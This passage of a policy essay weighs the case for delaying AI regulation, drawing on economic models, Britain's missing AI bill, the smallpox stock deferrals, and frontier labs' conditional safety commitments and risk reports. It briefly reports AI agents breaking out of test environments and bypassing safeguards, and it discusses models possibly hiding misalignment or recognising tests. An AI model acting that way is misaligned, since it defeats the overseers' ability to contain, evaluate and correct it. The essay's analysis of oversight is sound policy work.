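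Winter and Bullock's one firm limit is that preparation shouldn't significantly slow innovation. They call costs to innovation the only ones that aren't negligible. This leaves out the largest holding cost in the base example, the harm people suffer while there is no rule. Applying the limit also means prejudging some cases. Suppose an outside safety test would delay each major model by a month and occasionally catch a dangerous one. In a cost-benefit analysis, the government would weigh the delay against the danger, but under the limit it should be wary of the test as soon as the delay is significant.

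### When the need becomes clear

Winter and Bullock say several times when governments should act, but only loosely. They say governments should regulate if it becomes clear that they must address "some intolerable risk", or once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. They mention rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met as one useful tool, but they don't propose a condition. They also don't give a date by which a government should decide, or say what should happen if it misses that date.

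Bullock (2026) returned to the point in a shorter article that July, writing that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to make regulation a national security imperative. A reader replied that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem.

The omission matters because Winter and Bullock argue for building capacity early on the grounds that it will be too late to start once the risks are plain. Much the same is true of rules, since a legislature needs months or years to pass one and companies need time to comply. If "clear" means clear to nearly everybody, waiting for that point to regulate has the same fault they find in waiting to prepare, which is that action comes too late. They could fix this and keep their strategy by saying which test result or kind of incident would be enough and who would have to respond.

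### Whether waiting teaches anything

The first premise, that uncertainty will shrink, has received the most formal study, though economists have mostly asked how fast society should adopt AI rather than how soon to regulate it. Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption path is gradual and Gans's is faster because they differ on where the knowledge that reduces uncertainty comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a possible disaster arrives with time, however widely people use the technology. In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear, and each sector using AI then has an even chance of being unable to switch back. By their formula, the estimated risk falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best path in the example reaches full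 adoption in about 40 years if AI lifts growth by 0.6 percentage points, and in almost 60 if it lifts growth by 1.8. Adoption should be slower for the more productive technology because the damage grows with its capabilities. This result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of these parameters.

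Gans assumes instead that harms show up only through use. For example, a technology might yield 10 in each of two periods but have an even chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 25 in each period. Second-period results count for 90 percent as much as first-period ones. Adopting the technology everywhere loses 2.5 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society can then keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 4.5 on average, so full adoption gains 2 overall. If adoption can't be reversed, full adoption loses 4.75 on average, and society should not adopt the technology at all. If laboratory tests could show whether it is harmful without any public use, society should wait one period and gain the 4.5 without the initial loss.

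Gans notes that laboratory tests resolve less uncertainty when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Students may lose motivation when AI makes their essays hard to assess, or they may learn more by using AI as a personal tutor. A short trial can't show which effect will be larger in the long run.

Gans's result does not by itself justify holding rules back so that society can use AI and learn, because the gain of 2 depends entirely on someone withdrawing the technology once it proves harmful. If the government is less than about 70 percent likely to do so, full adoption produces a loss on average. Gans recommends investing in the ability to react, including licensed private regulators who could act faster than a ministry. Acemoglu and Lensman give another reason for early rules: firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too fast unless a tax restrains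 them or a rule keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Neither model supports letting adoption proceed without a means of reversing it.

### What a delay costs at the present speed

Both models treat AI as one technology that society gradually comes to understand, but AI keeps changing while people study it. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the trend held, a two-year delay would span nearly seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests, so a hundredfold increase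 would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

This trend undermines the first premise, though a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more harm and the trend may not continue. An evaluation that takes a year would describe systems with about a tenth of the time horizon of those in use when it appears. A year without incident from the weaker systems is poor evidence about the stronger ones. Officials could learn a great deal and still be no closer to a decision, because each finding would be about a model that people had stopped using. Such rapid change also makes fixed rules go out of date, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have done, so it favours rules that a regulator can update and evidence that arrives within weeks.

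On harm while governments wait, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee also points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has little control over the model afterwards. No later rule would fully undo the publication. Neither Rinehart nor Winter and Bullock quantify the harm such events do during the wait, although the third premise is a claim about that harm.

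### Britain's missing bill

Several governments have now deferred AI laws long enough to show what happened to the option of regulating later. Britain is the clearest case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that there was talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but that about 20 months after the 2024 speech, neither a bill nor a consultation had appeared.

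According to Tech Monitor, ministers first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit large language models for evaluation. They then postponed legislation to the next parliamentary session, planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright. The 2026 King's Speech mentioned no AI bill.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department that had been responsible for the promise. He appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister in the Cabinet and gave the government's AI testing institute to a taskforce that reports to him (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). The option to regulate is now held by different people from those who promised to use it.

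Since then ministers have given at least three reasons for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's argument at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since a developer who copies unlicensed material generally risks a civil suit but isn't forbidden to train.

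At the end of November Burnham gave a different reason, telling MPs that international principles should come before a national law. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them at their summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that he accepted governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but that there is still no timetable for a bill. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a third reason, which was that domestic legislation can't slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), and warned that tighter rules could make American systems harder to use in Britain.

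Only Burnham's reason is an argument for waiting. If Narayan is right, Britain has already acted. If Reynolds is right, a domestic law wouldn't work next year either, so delaying it keeps no option open. It would take different evidence to overturn each position, and none of the three ministers has said what would change his mind.

Parliament can still pass a law whenever a majority wants one, but the practical value of that option is less certain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the country's framework, among them that no law gives the government access to models, requires companies to report incidents or lets officials halt a deployment. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, isn't a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation to see their models. Winter and Bullock recommend building this kind of expertise and praise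 the institute for it. The narrow bill of 2024 could have given the institute the power to require access while leaving almost every other question open. By waiting for a more complete law, the government went without a power that would have made the wait more useful.

### Postponed dates in Europe and Colorado

The European Union and Colorado passed AI laws and then postponed requirements in them. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. The EU delayed these duties because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

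This postponement preserved the option to regulate. The duties take effect on a set date unless someone acts to change that, and a particular group of people has work to finish before then. But job applicants and others go without the protection for 16 more months, and deadlines lose some credibility, since a company that has seen one move may not prepare for the next.

Colorado's record is more mixed. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in August 2025 but failed to agree, so they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower act that takes effect in January 2027. Nobody had planned to use the first delay to gather evidence, but the fixed date forced legislators to come back and decide, which Britain's open-ended promise has not done.

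Both cases count against the second premise, that early rules are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue, with good examples, that regulation is sticky. The US Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, and the EU's act commits the EU to regulating models when regulating companies might have been better. But Colorado rewrote its act before the duties applied, and the EU moved its deadlines. A rule seems to be easiest to change between its adoption and its effective date, when companies have spent little on compliance and few people have come to rely on it. A legislature that doubts its own judgement can use that interval by passing the rule early and setting a later effective date.

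### A ban on state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a different kind of delay, a budget bill provision that would have barred US states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Supporters feared that companies would face conflicting state requirements. The final version shortened the ban to five years, exempted some general laws, and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

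Supporters of the proposal could describe it as waiting, since it would have put off regulation until Congress knew more. But it would have taken away the states' option to regulate AI for most of the period in which Winter and Bullock think transformative AI may arrive. Because Congress passes so few laws, the proposal would also have been hard to reverse, and a federal replacement was unlikely to follow soon. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead and override (or "preempt") some state laws, but they object to doing this before Congress decides how the country should treat AI. According to them, no earlier Congress had preempted state rules on an emerging technology before making that decision.

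President Trump revived part of the idea in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A later president can revoke the order, so it closes off fewer options than a ten-year statute would have. Winter and Bullock propose that Congress wait to see which state laws prove needlessly burdensome, then preempt those. This applies Gans's point about learning by use to the laws themselves, since Congress can hardly find out how burdensome state AI laws are if no state is allowed to enforce one.

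## Options that are never exercised, and the conditional promises of AI companies

An option goes unexercised when its trigger occurs or its time runs out and its holder still doesn't act. Britain's promised AI bill is hard to judge by that standard because ministers never named a trigger or a date. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) did set dates for destroying the last smallpox virus, and the leading AI companies have named capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards. Outsiders can compare these promises with what followed.

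### What a missing or late decision costs

In the safety rule example, with a harm of 40 per period, waiting is better than acting at once only if the agency is more than 62.5 percent likely to act on a confirmed danger. If that likelihood is 50 percent, waiting is worth 40. An analyst who assumed the agency would act would value waiting at 80 and wrongly recommend it.

Acting late also reduces the value of waiting, by 20 for each further period. An agency that takes three periods to act knows the truth and does exactly what it promised, but it ends up with 40. It would have done better to act at the start without knowing the truth.

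Most agencies neither act on the day nor refuse for ever. Suppose that once the agency has confirmed the danger, it has a one-in-three chance of acting at the end of each period. It then has about an 80 percent chance of acting while the rule is still worth more than it costs, which sounds safe enough. But waiting is worth only

⅓ × 80 + 2/9 × 60 + 4/27 × 40 + 8/81 × 20 ≈ 48

and the agency should have acted at once. Asking whether officials will act eventually is therefore too lenient a test.

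### Why the action doesn't come

Vague triggers are the simplest reason an option is never exercised. If a rule takes effect on evidence of "serious risk", the official who would have to impose it usually decides what counts as serious. Even an honest official can end up delaying the rule, because most people choosing between two reasonable readings prefer the one that avoids an immediate conflict.

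The person who must act also tends to suffer for acting. Firms complain to the minister who imposes a rule, while the people it protects may never learn that it saved them. Suppose an official feels the rule's whole cost of 100, but only part of the 260 that it still saves after one period. The official will act only if that part is above 38 percent. After three periods the rule saves only 180, so the official would have to feel 56 percent of it. Each delay therefore makes the next one more likely, even when everyone accepts the facts. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power to safety research faced a similar obstacle, since other teams wanted the same chips.

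Officials may also wait for proof they don't need, because one more study can always seem about to provide it. If no better evidence is coming, a rule that costs 100 and would prevent 260 in harm if the danger is real is worth adopting once the danger is more than 38 percent likely. An agency that insists on 95 percent certainty will do nothing when the probability is between 38 and 95 percent, which is most of the range where it should act.

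A new reason to wait can appear just as the old one runs out. Suppose the agency has confirmed the danger, and an adviser sees an even chance that a version of the rule costing 10 instead of 100 will be ready next period. If the adviser is right, waiting again saves 45 on average and allows 40 in harm, so the agency should wait. If the true chance is one in ten, waiting saves only 9 on average and still allows 40 in harm. The agency then loses 31 on average each time it waits because of such a forecast, and it can repeat the mistake every period unless somebody keeps a record of the earlier forecasts.

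### The last smallpox virus

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The last official stocks of the virus are in two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, has had the option of calling for their destruction ever since. Destroying the stocks would cost almost no money, but scientists would lose research material they could not easily replace. Keeping them carries a small risk of theft or escape. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working in a building where a laboratory handled the virus.

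The World Health Assembly first discussed destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus in 1986, according to MyJoyOnline. In 1990 WHO's advisers set a target date of the end of 1993, to give scientists time to sequence the virus's genome. Sequencing was a good trigger because anyone could see whether it had been done. Scientists completed it, but some virologists then argued that a sequence couldn't show how the virus causes disease and that future researchers might need live virus to find out. Others thought the sequence and harmless cloned fragments would be enough. The date passed, and in 1996 the Assembly chose June 1999 instead, largely to leave time for wider agreement.

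In 1999 the Assembly postponed destruction again, until 2002 at the latest. The scientific case for delay was more definite by then, because a committee of the US Institute of Medicine had just concluded that the most compelling reason to keep live virus was to develop antiviral drugs or new vaccines in case smallpox was released, by accident or on purpose. No approved drug existed, and the old vaccine was dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In 2002, months after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the Assembly extended the research once more. It asked that the work have definite aims and a time limit, but it set no new date for destruction.

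Four years later, delegates tried to restore a destruction date. The chair of their working group told reporters that they had negotiated "in front of the elevator, even in the restroom", according to CIDRAP News. They sent WHO's Executive Board a draft resolution that set the date at 2010. In 2007, the Assembly instead asked for a major review of the research, to be held in 2010.

After that review, the 2011 Assembly put off choosing a destruction date for three more years. It also reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete, as reported in CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). The United States and Russia had wanted a five-year delay, and Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed. The health policy organisation KFF describes a long argument between "destructionists", who thought the world would be safer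 without the virus, and "retentionists", who wanted more work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. In 2014 the Assembly again failed to agree. By then most of WHO's scientific advisers thought live virus was no longer needed to develop vaccines or tests, but they still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs. US regulators approved one such drug in 2018 and another in 2021. Before the 2024 Assembly, WHO was still inviting member states to consider whether and how research should continue, according to the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of campaigners who want the stocks destroyed.

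This was arguably prudent. Destruction is permanent, and the research produced results. When mpox, a related disease, spread internationally in 2022, many countries used vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox. The 1999 decision fits the theory especially well because it specified what scientists would try to make and by when.

The later deferrals are harder to defend. "Crucial research" has no agreed endpoint, because a second drug is always useful in case the virus resists the first, and a third in case it resists both. The governments that hold the stocks also run the research, and they benefit from the default of keeping them. The absence of an accident so far is weak evidence that the stocks are safe. If the chance of an escape were one in a thousand each year, thirty years would pass without one 97 percent of the time, yet a single escape could kill millions.

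In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. If a skilled team could do the same with smallpox, destroying the smallpox stocks would no longer remove the danger, but it could also be at least partly reversed. That weakens both the case for destruction and the case for waiting. A prudent holder of the stocks would have responded by reopening the decision and settling it.

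### The logic of if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind AI companies' conditional commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a company finds that its model can do this, it must make sure users can't easily get such help. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does, and companies don't have to pay for safeguards before the danger appears.

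A company that tests each model before anyone uses it can keep the harm during the wait close to zero. Under the safety rule, this makes waiting very attractive, as long as the tests work and the company keeps its promise. The advantage is smaller for dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, because the harm may begin before the model is tested.

The main current texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025.

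| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example of a trigger | AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress | A model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning that it opens unprecedented routes to severe harm | A model reaches a "critical capability level", such as giving substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon |
| Promised action | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published findings | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever the plans for release | Safeguards, and a review of the safety case before release |
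| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's management, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Dependence on rivals | A firm promise to delay only if Anthropic clearly leads or all close rivals are careful | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |

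All three leave the decision to the company that would lose out by acting. Anthropic has a partial check. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, must also approve the risk report.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic's promise used to be much stricter. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

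Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second is when it can't yet match its competitors' precautions and has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Neither promise applies to a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries people most, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Its chief executive says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise may seldom apply.

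Anthropic also adjusted individual triggers and safeguards as its models approached them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting its next security standard, ASL-3, into force, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons, and on 8 July the one for automated research. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. The reasoning is coherent, because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway acceleration, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross when Anthropic was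 close to it.

OpenAI made its largest published revision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, removing persuasion from the capabilities it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said such risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical threshold had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, so learning alone doesn't explain OpenAI's change.

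OpenAI added its clause about rivals in the same revision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that, before relaxing a requirement under this clause, the company would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions make the clause better than a silent exemption, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's internal safety group only makes recommendations and that management has the final say.

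The first serious test of the Critical threshold came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the threshold for cyberattacks. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching the threshold. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment, and it paused some training that summer and autumn. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it with safeguards. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, with those safeguards off, the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the institute said supported OpenAI's rating.

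So OpenAI did recognise its trigger, but the framework only required it to reduce the risk "sufficiently". A year earlier, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. A company can honour a commitment like that and still release a model that outsiders think it should have held back.

### Safeguards that companies did switch on

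These commitments have nevertheless led to action. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. The protections included tighter control over the model's weights and the use of classifiers, separate programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong.

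OpenAI did something similar that summer. In June it strengthened its biology safeguards as its models neared the High threshold, a step it now cites as the precedent for how it handles cyber risks. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached the threshold, again without definite proof. In August, tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for weapons-related help, and the company took extra precautions.

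Anthropic has also finished some promised work early. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside researchers it pays rewards to for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date.

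Anthropic took a more expensive step in November. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's stock market filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay counts against that prediction.

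Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence that conditional promises work, because the company chose to slow down when its policy didn't require it to. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay wasn't a response to any security incident, and he didn't mention a threshold among his reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

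The classifiers and access controls that companies switched on as safeguards in 2025 cost money and annoy some users, but they allow the product to stay on sale. The companies have a good record of acting on triggers when the burden was manageable, but that record is much weaker evidence of what they would do if the only adequate response were to give up a model.

### Reading the trigger

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually precise. It is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and plausibly owes much of that increase to AI. In the policy's example, progress normally multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, as much as two ordinary years would.

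Even with this definition, specialists struggled to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, which described its models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's illustration, that would mean multiplying by 76 instead of 81, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

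More data didn't settle the matter because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic also removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

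Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This matters because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in a benchmark trend. Anthropic had admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

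This is a strength of the policy, because a trigger that responds only to confirmed acceleration would repeat the agency's mistake of acting three periods late. The weakness is the planned response, which consists of security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and public reporting. Any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold must also go to an outside reviewer. These measures are useful, and some were already under way, but none requires Anthropic to slow the research that is accelerating. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

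Misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is even harder to measure. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

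METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

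Their reason for agreeing that a model is safe matters more than the agreement. If the model is safe because its alignment is sound, the finding may carry over to the next model, but if it is safe because it lacks some ability, the finding no longer holds once a later model acquires that ability. At the pace of progress METR has measured, even a three-month-old report may describe a much weaker system than the current one.

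Anthropic's November judgement on biology raises the same difficulty. The company already applies protections for models that could help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold concerns new weapons capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Nobody can settle the question by having a team design and build such a weapon, so testers have to infer the answer from smaller tasks.

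When triggers are this hard to read, a company should decide how sure to be before acting by comparing the harm each mistake would do. Suppose missing a danger would do 100 times as much harm as adding an unnecessary safeguard. The company should then add the safeguard once the danger is more than about 1 percent likely. A finding that a model has "probably not" crossed the line wouldn't justify holding back. Anthropic used similar reasoning with Claude Opus 4, when it acted because it couldn't rule the danger out. The planned response to the higher biology threshold is mostly to extend existing protections to more kinds of use and to share warnings with policymakers. That burden may be small enough to justify doing the same again.

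### Revising a promise after learning

The companies reply that the purpose of flexibility is to let them revise a promise after learning something. Anthropic (2026) made this argument when it rewrote its policy after more than two years of using it. It had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. It also came to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and that a careful developer who stopped alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". McGrath and colleagues defended changes of course in business ventures on similar grounds.

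Some of Anthropic's revisions fit this defence well. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the threshold it first chose didn't warrant them. It kept that ability as a checkpoint for more tests. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports, which makes the company easier to hold to account.

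The February 2026 rewrite is a different kind of change. Anthropic's standard for keeping catastrophic risk low is as demanding as before, as its strict recommendations for the industry show, but the company is no longer willing to meet that standard alone. It may well be right about what happens when one company stops, though competition was already well known in 2023, when it made the original promise without a condition about competitors. Anyone who had relied on that promise learned in 2026 that it depended on what other companies did.

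Outsiders therefore have to allow for the chance that a company will revise its promise or refuse to act on it. If a company has a 75 percent chance of leaving its promise intact, and then an 80 percent chance of acting on it, the chance of action is 60 percent. That is below the 62.5 percent minimum in the safety rule example, although either figure alone would be above it. A government that postpones a law because companies have promised to restrain themselves is relying on an option that the companies hold and can rewrite.

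Since 2025 the law has made it harder for AI companies to revise their safety frameworks silently. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with their reasons. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with this law and with the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, which OpenAI's management can still drop at any time.

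## Staged licensing and the difficulty of stopping

Under staged licensing, a company finishes one step, somebody reviews the results, and the company needs permission to take the next. Because the reviews are scheduled, nobody has to notice a trigger or remember an old promise, which avoids some of the trouble with conditional commitments. But staging preserves the option to abandon a project, and as Adner and Levinthal argued, that option is worth nothing unless somebody is prepared to stop. Reviewers stop projects less often than the people who design the stages expect, for some bad reasons and one good one.

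### Three reasons to continue

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that it should be stopped. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in a 1976 experiment in which business students divided a company's research money between two divisions. Some students chose which division to back first, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the favoured division then did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since cutting the division off would have meant admitting a mistake.

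Sunk costs can produce the same behaviour without any wish to save face. Gnutek's *Behavioral biases in capital budgeting* gives the example of a project that has already lost $2,000. The manager can abandon it and collect $1,000 for certain, or continue with an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, which has the same expected value. A manager who disregards the earlier loss sees a sure gain and usually takes it. If the manager still counts that loss, the choice is between a sure loss of $1,000 and an even chance of breaking even or losing the full $2,000, and people facing losses tend to gamble.

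The laboratory evidence is weaker than the fame of Staw's study suggests. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a replication attempt with 365 people, who showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising projects.

Organisations also create pressure to continue. A project usually has a champion whose reputation depends on it. If a committee approved the earlier stages, its members share the blame for stopping, but they can also spread the blame for carrying on. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that people trust decision-makers who escalate their commitment and that these decision-makers tend to be trustworthy. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) compares 15 published cases of large information systems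 in trouble. It attributes the projects' persistence to the several respectable justifications available within an institution, and finds that decision-makers use different ones at different stages.

Finally, a project may continue because that is the right decision. This isn't strictly escalation of commitment, because the evidence didn't justify stopping.

### A project with three stages

The sunk costs behind what Adner called "rational escalation" also weaken staged reviews. Suppose a project has three stages costing 40 each, and its sponsors begin it hoping for a result worth 150. After the first stage, they learn it will be worth only 100. The project as a whole will now lose 20, but they should continue, because spending another 80 will get them a result worth 100.

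The value needed to justify continuing the project falls as the sponsors spend money. The result must be worth at least 120 before the start, 80 after the first stage and 40 after the second. If the estimate drops again after the second stage, from 100 to 50, the sponsors should still spend the last 40, though they will lose 70 overall.

The reviews will therefore not stop every project that is worth less than its full cost. Suppose the value that emerges after the first stage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 240, with an average of 150. A third of projects turn out to be worth less than the full cost of 120, but a sensible reviewer stops only the one in nine worth less than the remaining cost of 80.

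Staging protects against a bad project mainly when the first stage is informative and most of the cost is still to come. If the first stage cost 10 and left 110 to spend, for example, the reviewer would stop any project worth less than 110, which is 28 percent of projects.

### What happens at the review

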